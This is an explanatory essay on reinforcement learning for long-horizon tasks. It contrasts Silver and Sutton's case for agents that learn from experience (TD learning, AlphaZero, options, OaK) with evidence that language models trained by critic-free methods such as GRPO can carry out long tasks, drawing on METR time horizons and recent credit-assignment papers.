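In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton imagine an AI system trained on the thoughts of people who lived 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits. A system trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics, and imitating Newton's contemporaries more closely wouldn't have led it to quantum mechanics. People got further by making predictions, running experiments and changing their minds, and Silver and Sutton think machines will have to do the same.

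In *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a language model learns what a person said in a given situation but gets no signal in normal use about whether this was the right thing to say. An agent with a goal does get such a signal, because its reward rises or falls. If it also predicts the results of its actions, it can compare each prediction with what happens.

This argument builds on Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that, over several decades, methods that improve with more computing power, mainly search and learning, overtook methods that relied on researchers' knowledge of chess, speech or vision. Sutton accepts that language models partly fit this pattern, because they use enormous amounts of computing power. But he expects them to run out of human text and be overtaken by agents that produce their own experience.

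Silver and Sutton want these agents to learn from one long stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of from short, separate conversations. The agents would act on the world directly, through software, instruments or robots, and plan by predicting the consequences of their actions. Their rewards would also come from the world. If someone asked a health assistant to improve her fitness, for example, a neural network would combine her heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a single reward, and the system would adjust the network based on how satisfied she was with the results.

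This is their answer to the problem that open-ended goals have no ready-made score. They contrast it with "human prejudgement", where a rater scores an answer before anyone has tried it. MONA's approval score is a prejudgement in this sense. A rater can't reward an idea she doesn't recognise as good, so the ideas an agent learns from her can't get far ahead of her own. The health assistant still depends on human judgement, but the user judges results she has experienced.

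Patel asked Sutton how an agent could learn from a reward that comes once in ten years, as when a founder sells a company. Sutton's answer was TD learning. Suppose a sale is worth 1,000 points and a founder thinks she has a 10% chance of making one. Ignoring discounting, her position is worth 100 points. She then signs up a large hospital as a customer and raises her estimate to 15%, so her position is now worth 150 points. The TD error is +50, and it reinforces whatever she did to win the customer, years before any sale.

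This works if the 15% estimate is about right. A backgammon program can check such estimates against the results of a million games. The founder will start perhaps three companies in her life, so most of what she knows about the importance of a first big customer comes from other people's companies. An agent with no human knowledge would have to get that knowledge some other way.

### From backgammon to Go

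Gerald Tesauro's backgammon programs gave Sutton's side its first strong evidence. Neurogammon learned from moves that experts had chosen, while TD-Gammon started with random play and learned by TD from games against itself. The first version of TD-Gammon matched the best existing programs after about 300,000 games, according to the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). Tesauro then added a short search, more training and features based on expert knowledge. After 1.5 million training games, a later version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. Leading players changed some of their opening moves after studying the program's choices.

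In 2015 DeepMind published results for DQN (deep Q-network), which combines Q-learning with a deep neural network. DQN learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score, with the same settings for every game. After the equivalent of about 38 days of play on each game, it reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them.

DQN used γ = 0.99 and made 15 decisions a second, so its discount horizon was less than 7 seconds. It did no better than random play on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring.

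AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, started by imitating about 30 million positions from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. DeepMind also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network to imitate human experts. The copy was better at predicting the experts' moves, but the self-taught network beat it within a day of training.

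Huang and Lin, partners at Sequoia Capital, which has invested in Silver's new company, overstate the effect of removing human training data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, they credit it with raising AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. (A 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.) But DeepMind had also changed the network and the search. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it shared AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm, though it started from human games and used some hand-designed features. AlphaGo Master reached 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. This suggests that starting from human games did hold the program back, but that most of the improvement had other causes.

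### How AlphaZero's search stops early

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in late 2017, applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In chess it played 44 million training games against itself. It then won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves, so looking 80 moves ahead, to the end of a typical game, means considering about 10¹²³ sequences. AlphaZero's value network removes the need to search that far. It rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win), and the program uses this number in place of the game's result.

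AlphaZero builds its search one line of play at a time. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found so far after move a. P(s, a) is the probability that a policy network gives the move, N(s) and N(s, a) count how often the search has visited the position and tried the move, and c is a constant. The second part favours moves that the policy network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a position it hasn't examined before, it stops there and the network computes v. The program then includes v in the average for every move that led to the position, changing the sign for the opponent's moves. During training, it did this 800 times before each move and then usually played the move it had tried most often.

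For example, suppose the network values one move at +0.3 and another at +0.1. The search then finds a strong reply to the first move that leads to positions worth about −0.4. As the program examines this reply more often, the first move's average value falls, and the program switches to the other move. The network misjudged the position after the first move, but it could judge the position after the reply, where the damage was easier to see.

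AlphaZero's value network learned from the final results of its games (Monte Carlo returns) rather than from its own later estimates (bootstrapping), so errors couldn't build up along a chain of estimates. But this requires millions of finished games, each with a clear result. The search also requires the rules of the game, although DeepMind's later program MuZero replaced them with a learned model.

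### OpenAI Five and long games

OpenAI Five was evidence that an agent can learn much longer tasks without a hierarchy, in which one part of the agent sets goals and another works out how to reach them. Many researchers had thought such tasks would require one. OpenAI Five played *Dota 2*, a video game in which two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes. It made 7.5 decisions a second, or about 20,000 in a game, compared with about 80 in a typical chess game.

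OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, its *Dota 2* system, using a policy-gradient method with a critic but no hierarchy. In the version it described in 2018, OpenAI raised the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training, which extended the discount horizon from 67 seconds to about 7.4 minutes. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. By then OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of *Dota 2* over ten months.

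The discount horizon was still only about a sixth of a game. At γ = 0.9997, a win 20,000 decisions away is worth 0.25% of its full value. OpenAI's researchers partly compensated with extra rewards for things like gold and kills, chosen using their knowledge of the game. They also limited the choice of characters and scripted some decisions. OpenAI Five shows that a standard algorithm can handle a much longer task than many researchers expected, if it has enough practice and someone can define progress along the way.

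### Options and a day-long task

For tasks that last days, Sutton favours larger steps. In 1999 he, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined an option as a course of action with three parts: a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy π to follow while it runs, and a stopping rule β(s), which gives the probability of stopping on reaching state s. For a kitchen robot, "put the plates away" could be an option. The robot can start it whenever clean plates are on the counter and stops when the counter is clear. A single action is an option that always stops after one step.

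The Bellman optimality equation needs only small changes to work with options:

V∗(s) = maxₒ ( R(s, o) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, o) V∗(s′) )

V∗ is now the best value the agent can get by choosing among its options. R(s, o) is the expected discounted reward while option o runs. P(s′ | s, o) combines the chance of stopping in state s′ with the discount for the time it takes to get there:

P(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ × (probability that o stops in s′ after exactly k steps)

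This is why γ no longer appears in the main equation. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step while putting the plates away, which takes two steps half the time and four steps the other half. With γ = 0.9, R is −2.67, the average of −1.90 and −3.44. The discount is 0.73, the average of 0.9² and 0.9⁴. If a clear counter is worth 10 points, the option is worth −2.67 + 7.33 = 4.66.

Suppose the robot has a 24-hour task. It can make one decision per second or choose among options that last ten minutes each.

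| | One-second steps | Ten-minute options |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in 24 hours | 86,400 | 144 |
| γ per decision, for a discount horizon of one day | 0.999988 | 0.9931 |
| Sweeps of value iteration to cut the error to 1% | about 398,000 | about 660 |

Options cut the number of decisions in a day by a factor of 600, from 86,400 to 144. This also helps one-step TD learning, because information about a reward at the end of the day has to pass back through fewer decisions.

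The robot still has to act every second, so it needs a policy for the 600 steps within each option. But learning to put plates away is a much shorter problem than planning a day, and the robot can use the skill every evening. Options can also make the result worse. If every available option takes ten minutes, the robot can't respond to a pan that catches fire in the second minute. Sutton, Precup and Singh showed that if an agent's values are exact, dropping an option partway through when another has a higher value never lowers the expected return.

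The harder problem is where the options come from. If engineers have to write them, the robot can plan only with the skills they thought of, so it still relies on human knowledge in the way Sutton wants to avoid.

### Sutton's OaK architecture

OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, is Sutton's design for an agent that finds its own options. The abstract of his talk, in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), describes an agent that never stops learning and that creates its abstractions in five steps. (Amii is an AI research institute in Alberta.) A kitchen robot might go through them like this:

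1. The robot constructs a feature, a quantity it can compute from what it has observed. One such feature might be 1 when the sink is empty and 0 otherwise.
2. It sets itself a subtask based on the feature, which is to reach a state where the sink is empty.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask, including when to stop.
4. It learns a model of the option. The model might predict that emptying a full sink takes 20 minutes and leaves wet plates on the rack.
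5. It plans with the model. To decide whether to wash up before cooking, it compares predicted results without working through every movement of its arm.

In earlier work, Sutton and his colleagues worked out how to keep such a subtask from conflicting with the main goal. The option learns to maximise

r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ rₖ + γᵏ ( V(sₖ) + b f(sₖ) )

where f is the feature, b is the size of a bonus for reaching it and k is the step at which the option stops. If the robot cared only about the bonus, it might empty the sink by throwing the plates on the floor. The ordinary rewards and V(sₖ) count the broken plates against it.

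The robot can then build new features out of what it has learned and repeat the process. It keeps the features that lead to useful plans and replaces the others. Sutton hopes that this cycle will eventually produce abstractions as large as "fly to another city" without anyone supplying them.

By Sutton's own account, important parts of his approach don't work yet. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called continual deep learning almost the most important missing piece, because the other parts depend on it. When a neural network learns from one new example at a time, it tends to lose what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks he can fix this by giving every weight in the network its own step size, which the agent also learns, so that new examples hardly change the weights that store old knowledge.

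He also wants the network to keep trying out new units. He and his colleagues published an algorithm for this, continual backpropagation, in *Nature* in 2024. When they trained ordinary networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Continual backpropagation resets a few little-used units to random values during training, and this kept the networks able to learn. But they measured how well the networks learned new tasks, so the result doesn't show that the algorithm prevents a network from forgetting old ones.

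Another gap is feature construction. *Rich Sutton's OaK Architecture Summary* (2025), another person's notes on his talk, reports that no efficient method exists, so the agent would have to generate candidate features by rules of thumb and test them.

Sutton also said in the interview that no agent has learned a model of the world and then planned with it, though he suspected there might be a counterexample. MuZero and Dreamer both look like counterexamples. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the agent discovered itself. In that form, the claim is that nobody has yet made the last three steps of OaK work together in a complex environment, using features the agent found for itself.

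### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to pursue these ideas. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reported in January that Silver had set up Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026), the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, in the largest seed round in European history. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, also invested in the company. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that Google Cloud would supply the company's computing power.

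Ineffable's plan is the purest example of learning from experience. Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that starts without any human data and discovers everything from motor skills to new mathematics by acting "in a world built to teach it". They don't say who will build this world or what it will contain, although such an agent can learn only what its world allows.

Sutton and Javed launched Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026, after leaving Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's AI company. They want to develop algorithms that learn in real time "without storing or replaying data", as The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture* reported. Unlike these algorithms, DQN kept its last million experiences and learned from each several times. Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed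 told Sequoia that this is impossible with today's memory chips, but he thinks it could be possible within five to ten years.

Public reports up to early October 2026 describe no trained system and no experimental result from either company. Sutton's published work on OaK is mainly talks and academic work on separate parts of it. Javed expects the new methods to do worse than existing ones at first, and he thinks the big AI companies can't accept that setback. This is plausible, but it also means outsiders could learn little from poor early results about whether the approach works.

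### Cheap resets and exact scores

The most serious objection to this case is that nearly all the evidence for it comes from games, where a program can easily start over and the rules give an exact score. A bankrupt company can't go back to its first day, and it may take years to find out whether a medical treatment did more good than harm.

For goals without exact scores, Silver and Sutton propose using measurements from the world, such as the health assistant's heart-rate data. Such measurements are available for many goals and don't require an expert to recognise a good idea in advance. But a lower resting heart rate is only a sign of better health, just as monthly profit is only a sign of a good repair shop, and an agent could lower someone's heart rate without making them healthier.

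Sutton points to animals as evidence that agents can learn without resets. A squirrel learns to get into a bird feeder in a single life, without a simulator. This shows that learning from one stream of experience is possible, but the squirrel starts with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Sutton accepts prior knowledge as long as the agent keeps learning. He expects people to copy trained robots, so that each new one starts with what an earlier one learned.

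Copies of an agent could also gather experience in parallel. A thousand robots working for a month would collect about 83 years of it. Matching the 45,000 years that OpenAI Five needed for one video game would take 540,000 robots a month, so real-world agents will also have to learn much more from each hour of experience.

Sequoia's interviewers told Sutton and Javed that self-driving car companies already train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that such a simulator needs a large team of engineers, who have to correct it whenever they find that it differs from real roads. He doubts that we should settle for solving only the problems that justify such a team. Sutton added that the world is so much more complex than any simulator that a car will always encounter something unexpected.

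Supporters of learning from experience agree that agents should practise in simulation, but they want each agent to learn its own simulator from experience and correct it when its predictions fail. The agent could then make most of its mistakes in the simulator, where they would do almost no harm. It would need to keep learning without forgetting and to plan with abstractions it had found for itself. Sutton and Javed say current systems lack both abilities.

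## The case that language models can pursue long tasks without learned values

The founder in Sutton's example learned mainly from hearing about other people's companies that a first big customer matters. A language model has read about those companies too. Pretraining on text may therefore supply the plans and common sense, so reinforcement learning only has to teach the model to carry out plans reliably. Many developers now do this reinforcement learning without a critic. They let the model attempt a task several times, check the results and reinforce what it did in the successful attempts.

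### Starting from plans that people wrote down

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its payroll program overpays part-time staff. An agent that started with random moves, as AlphaZero did, would type random characters into the terminal and never earn a reward. A pretrained model can already imitate programmers, who reproduce the error first, then read the code that adds up the hours, change it and run the tests. It may succeed in only one attempt out of ten, but reinforcement learning can use those successes to make it succeed more often.

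The task is still a sequence of decisions. The state is all the text so far, including the request, the agent's commands and the computer's replies. Each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the tokens between two replies make up a turn. The agent samples each token from its policy without comparing values. It can look ahead in words, for example by writing, before it makes a change, that the change would also affect the pension calculation. This written reasoning can be long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on hard mathematics competition problems.

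### A group average instead of a critic

DeepSeek introduced the best-known critic-free method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in 2024. It is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method OpenAI used to train OpenAI Five. De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues note in *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) that PPO training for language models typically keeps four large models in memory: the policy, the critic, a frozen reference copy of the policy and a model that scores the answers. GRPO removes the critic. If a program can check the answers, the scoring model isn't needed either.

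For each task, the model makes a group of attempts. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, every token in it gets the same advantage:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the payroll agent makes eight attempts. Two fix the program and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each successful attempt gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each failed one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score, so any pointless detours in a successful attempt get +1.73 and any good ideas in a failed one get −0.58.

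GRPO then adjusts the policy's parameters θ to increase

J(θ) = average over attempts and tokens of min( ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Â ) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε = 0.2, the objective gives no further benefit once a token from a successful attempt has become 20% more likely. KL measures how far the policy has moved from the frozen reference model, and β sets the weight of the penalty for moving.

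The model learns from a group only if the group contains both successes and failures. If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. With a success rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups. GRPO therefore depends on a pretrained model that already succeeds at the task occasionally, or on easier tasks at first.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements are the best evidence that language models can do long tasks. METR gives skilled people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

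| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

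METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its 12-hour measurement for Claude Opus 4.6 is the latest that its tests can support. It published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider them robust. By early October 2026, METR had not published a time horizon for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

A 12-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model takes. METR also warns against treating the horizon as how long a model can work alone. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scores, so they are much more like a long video game than running a repair shop.

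### How reliability limits length

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake. The probability that it gets H steps right is pᴴ, so it has even odds of finishing when

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

If any failed step ends the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance of finishing 693 steps. For an 80% chance of finishing, the limits are 22 and 223 steps. A short test would barely distinguish the two agents, but the second can do tasks ten times as long. By this arithmetic, agents could reach much longer tasks just by making fewer errors, without any new method of planning.

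Real agents can recover from many mistakes. Zhang cites a software-engineering test in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a single wrong token ruined the attempt, an agent would need an error rate below one in 189,000 tokens to have even odds of success. But an agent that types a wrong file name sees an error message and tries again. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and repairs nine out of ten has the same odds of success as one that makes a mistake in 0.1% and repairs none.

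The philosopher Toby Ord applied a similar model to METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He found that the early results roughly fitted a constant hazard, meaning that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task (measured in human working time). If T₅₀ is its 50% time horizon, its success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

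A model with a horizon of 12 hours would then succeed on 25% of 24-hour tasks. It would reach 80% reliability on tasks of just under four hours, and 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. Even if horizons keep doubling every four months, models would take about two years to reach 99% reliability on the tasks they now complete half the time.

Later measurements fit Ord's constant-hazard model less well. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, on an older set of tasks, it found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should have been 93 minutes. Claude failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than Ord's formula predicts. This may be because an agent's risk of failure falls once it is well into a task, or because Claude couldn't do some tasks, whatever their length. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon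 ran from under two hours to over 20 hours, so the result is weak evidence for either explanation.

Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. Every turn, they named some of the words, and the model had to add the matching numbers to a running total. Even models that made almost no mistakes at first got worse as the run went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in earlier turns, the models made more new ones, and this was also true of larger models. So one error makes the next more likely, which the simple formula leaves out. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided this effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

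In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the history from the model. They used a small language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, fresh copies of the model received only the current position and the previous move, and they voted until one answer led by a fixed margin. The system made no mistakes, but the researchers supplied the strategy, and each move had one right answer. Voting would help much less with the payroll bug if all the copies made the same mistake about the program.

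### One score for a hundred turns

None of this explains how training can make an agent more reliable when each attempt gets only one score, at the end. Suppose the payroll agent starts with a 25% chance of success. In turn 3 it finds the faulty function, which raises its chance to 80%. In turn 97 it deletes a file it needs, and the attempt fails. With an accurate value function, the TD errors would be +0.55 in turn 3, −0.80 in turn 97 and close to zero elsewhere. GRPO, before it divides by the standard deviation, gives −0.25 to each of the hundred turns. The two TD errors also add up to −0.25, so GRPO's figure is the right total but doesn't show which turns produced it.

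*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out a related flaw. GRPO compares the result with the average success rate from the start, even when the agent has since reached a much better or worse position. Failing from a position with an 80% chance of success should count as a bigger mistake than failing from one with a 25% chance.

Comparing attempts can make up for some of this. Suppose three of the eight attempts begin by running the tests, and both successes are among them. Opening with the tests gets 1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58 = +2.89 in total, and the other openings get −2.89. If all eight attempts had begun with the tests, the total would have been zero. In general, for attempts of equal length, an action's total is

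n × (success rate after the action − success rate of the group) / (standard deviation)

where n is the number of attempts that took it. The difference between the two success rates is a Monte Carlo estimate of Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage. GRPO thus estimates the value of the first turn correctly on average without training a critic.

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) describes this hidden credit assignment at the token level. The paper applied GRPO updates repeatedly to one fixed batch of attempts. It compared the expected reward after tokens that the updates made more likely with the expected reward after tokens they made less likely. The gap between the two grew with every update.

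The calculation is exact only for attempts that share the same state. All attempts share a state at turn 1, but by turn 50 each has its own history, and there may be no other attempt to compare it with. The network can still generalise from similar histories, though not necessarily correctly.

Zhang shows that the text of an attempt may not be enough to tell whether an action helped. Suppose an agent sometimes sends a payment twice, depending on a server fault that its log doesn't record. Every payment in the log arrives, so the second one might have been essential or useless. Researchers can't find out which from more logs of the same kind. They would have to restore the server to the same state and try both sending and not sending the second payment, which they can do in a test system but rarely on the live web.

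Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, offer a different explanation of why critic-free training works. When a network learns, backpropagation calculates how a small change in each internal quantity would affect the objective. The researchers first treat the model's output as continuous, with a smooth reward. The signal that reaches step t is then λₜ = ∂Rₜ/∂sₜ, where Rₜ is the return from that step, and on average

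E[λₜ | sₜ] = ∂V(sₜ)/∂sₜ

So the signal shows which small changes to the state would increase future reward. A critic could also have provided this information. Real tokens are discrete, and choosing one blocks the signal. But in a transformer, the network design behind most language models, later tokens draw directly on the internal states of earlier ones, so part of the signal can bypass the chosen token. The researchers show that the missing part is at most a constant times √(entropy / log of the vocabulary size), which is small when the model is almost certain of its next token.

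This supports critic-free training most strongly for a single piece of text and least strongly for long agent tasks. The bound is loosest when a model is uncertain, as it usually is when choosing between two strategies. A web search between turns also happens outside the network, so backpropagation can't calculate how a different query would have changed the results.

### When a critic helps

De Oliveira and colleagues compared PPO, which uses a critic, with several critic-free methods on five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated humanoid walk. They trained each agent for a million steps and repeated each configuration ten times. PPO did much better than every critic-free method on four of the tasks. The exception was the pole task, where PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, none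 of the critic-free methods learned without discounting. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so there is no clear separation between good and bad attempts.

These agents started from random behaviour, without pretraining. Their groups of attempts came from parallel simulations that may have started from different states, whereas a language model's attempts all start from the same request. The results show that GRPO is a poor general replacement for a critic, but they don't show whether language models need one.

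Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, ran the comparison with language models. They measure a critic by its explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V(s)) / Var(G)

where G is the return. EV is 1 if the critic predicts every return exactly and 0 if it does no better than a constant. It is negative if the critic does worse, in which case it adds noise to the policy's updates. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the critic did worse than a constant for about the first 150 training steps. EVPO therefore uses the critic when EV is positive and the group average when it isn't.

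| Best success rate | GRPO | PPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 15.6% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake (crossing a slippery grid) | 23.4% | 61.1% | 68.4% |
| WebShop (a simulated online shop) | 14.3% | 25.2% | 30.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 37.9% | 37.3% | 41.6% |

The critic helped a great deal in the three tasks where the agent takes several turns, but made almost no difference in mathematics, where the agent writes one continuous answer. Pan and colleagues tested each method on only 32 problems per task, with 16 attempts at each, so the small differences in mathematics mean little.

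Critics for language models are also hard to train. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how likely a fixed model was to solve a maths problem, given its partial solution. Larger critics were hardly more accurate than smaller ones, and accuracy varied a lot between repeated runs. An ordinary critic makes its estimate in a single pass through the network. Judging a partial solution can require working out the rest, and theory suggests that one pass may not be enough to do this, however large the network.

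Shan and colleagues therefore let the critic write out its reasoning before it scored the solution from 0 to 10. Larger versions of this critic were more accurate. The model trained with it averaged 51.9% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.2% for GRPO and 50.4% for PPO with a pretrained ordinary critic. It was clearly ahead on two benchmarks and slightly behind GRPO on one. Each training iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO, which is a large increase for a gain of less than two points.

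Smaller critics may be a solution that needs less compute. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando Ceron and colleagues train several small critics on different parts of the data and use their disagreements to adjust the policy's updates. They report gains over classic PPO of more than 6% for a model with 4 billion parameters and about 3% for models with 8 and 14 billion. These results don't show how much the critics would add to a GRPO-trained model.

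In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied where a critic's values change during longer tasks. They recorded 2,048 attempts by a search agent, totaling 16,323 turns. In the median attempt, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the critic's values. An agent's prospects seem to change mainly when it gets a reply from the outside world, and much less while it is writing.

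The MPO method first calculates a TD error for each whole turn and passes credit back from later turns to earlier ones. With the settings used, credit reaches back about five turns. MPO then gives some tokens within each turn more credit and others less, while keeping the turn's average the same.

| Success on the first attempt, 4-billion-parameter model | GRPO | PPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (multi-step search) | 39.3% | 40.9% | 48.1% |
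| GAIA (general assistant questions) | 33.9% | 31.7% | 39.5% |
| HLE (expert-level questions) | 8.5% | 7.2% | 9.9% |
| Automation Bench (automation tasks) | 4.3% | 11.7% | 13.3% |

MPO also beat GRPO on every measure with a 30-billion-parameter model. Plain PPO did worse than GRPO on two of the benchmarks in the table, so a critic alone isn't enough. Ren and colleagues trained each model once per setting and reported its best checkpoint, which may inflate the results. Those choices could hardly explain the difference on Automation Bench, where PPO scored nearly three times as high as GRPO.

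### Credit for each turn without training a critic

A pretrained model can also help to assign credit without learning a value function. In *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a frozen copy of the original model estimates how likely the correct answer is after each tool call. The agent might be looking for a singer's birthplace, for example, and the name of the town becomes more predictable once the agent has opened the right biography. If dₖ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after k calls, plus a small constant, then

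V(Sₖ) = ln(d₀ / dₖ)

and the credit for the next call is V(Sₖ₊₁) − V(Sₖ) = ln(dₖ / dₖ₊₁). A search that halves the remaining gap gets +0.69, and one that doubles it gets −0.69. An agent can't collect extra credit by going back and forth, because the gains and losses cancel. TRACE averages the credit over three turns, since a search often pays off only when the agent opens a page, and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

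Tao and colleagues trained agents that could make up to 60 tool calls per question. TRACE raised the average score on four search benchmarks from GRPO's 29.5% to 34.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 32.5% to 38.1% for a 30-billion-parameter model. But TRACE was sensitive to its settings. When they spread the credit over too many turns, the smaller model scored 28.9% on BrowseComp-Plus, below its 30.0% with GRPO alone. TRACE also requires a short answer that the developers already know, so it couldn't help train an agent to reconcile two estranged brothers.

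Tan and colleagues use the model to score its own actions in hindsight. After a successful attempt, they add the outcome to the prompt, calculate how likely each action now is compared with the attempt's average, and give more credit to the likelier ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate on WebShop from 66.1% to 73.8%, and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, from 77.6% to 91.4%. The method could still give credit to actions that are merely typical of a successful attempt.

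In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes summaries as its context fills up and cites the turns that gave it the most important evidence. A cited turn gets extra credit if similar turns are cited in several successful attempts and no failed ones, and extra blame in the opposite case. On BrowseComp-Plus, the method beat its strongest rival by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set had only 83 questions, so these differences amount to about seven and five questions.

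### What frontier laboratories disclose

DeepSeek has reported that it trained R1 with GRPO, which has no critic, and rewards for correct answers. Alibaba's Qwen team has also used GRPO and has published a successor called GSPO. OpenAI used a critic when it trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with PPO in 2022. ByteDance has published one leading method with a critic (VAPO) and one without (DAPO).

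OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say they use reinforcement learning but have published no comparable account of how they train their current agents. Outsiders don't know whether these companies use critics, how they divide credit between turns or how long their training tasks are. These companies built nearly all the models in METR's series that have horizons above an hour. METR's results therefore show that language models can do long tasks, but not that they learned to do so without a critic.

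The open experiments give more direct support. In Tao and colleagues' tests on BrowseComp-Plus, GRPO alone raised the smaller model's score from 7.2% to 30.0%, and TRACE raised it to 35.6%. The larger model's score rose from 8.4% to 36.4% with GRPO alone and to 42.6% with TRACE. GRPO produced about four-fifths of the total improvement, although it gave the agents only one reward at the end and no information about which turns had mattered.

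### Value estimation under other names

Unlike a Q-learner, a GRPO-trained agent acts without calculating the value of its options, so in that sense GRPO replaces learned values. During training, though, the average reward across each group of attempts is a Monte Carlo estimate of the starting state's value, which GRPO discards after each update. TRACE goes further by estimating a value after every tool call and using TD errors as rewards, although Tao and colleagues call it critic-free.

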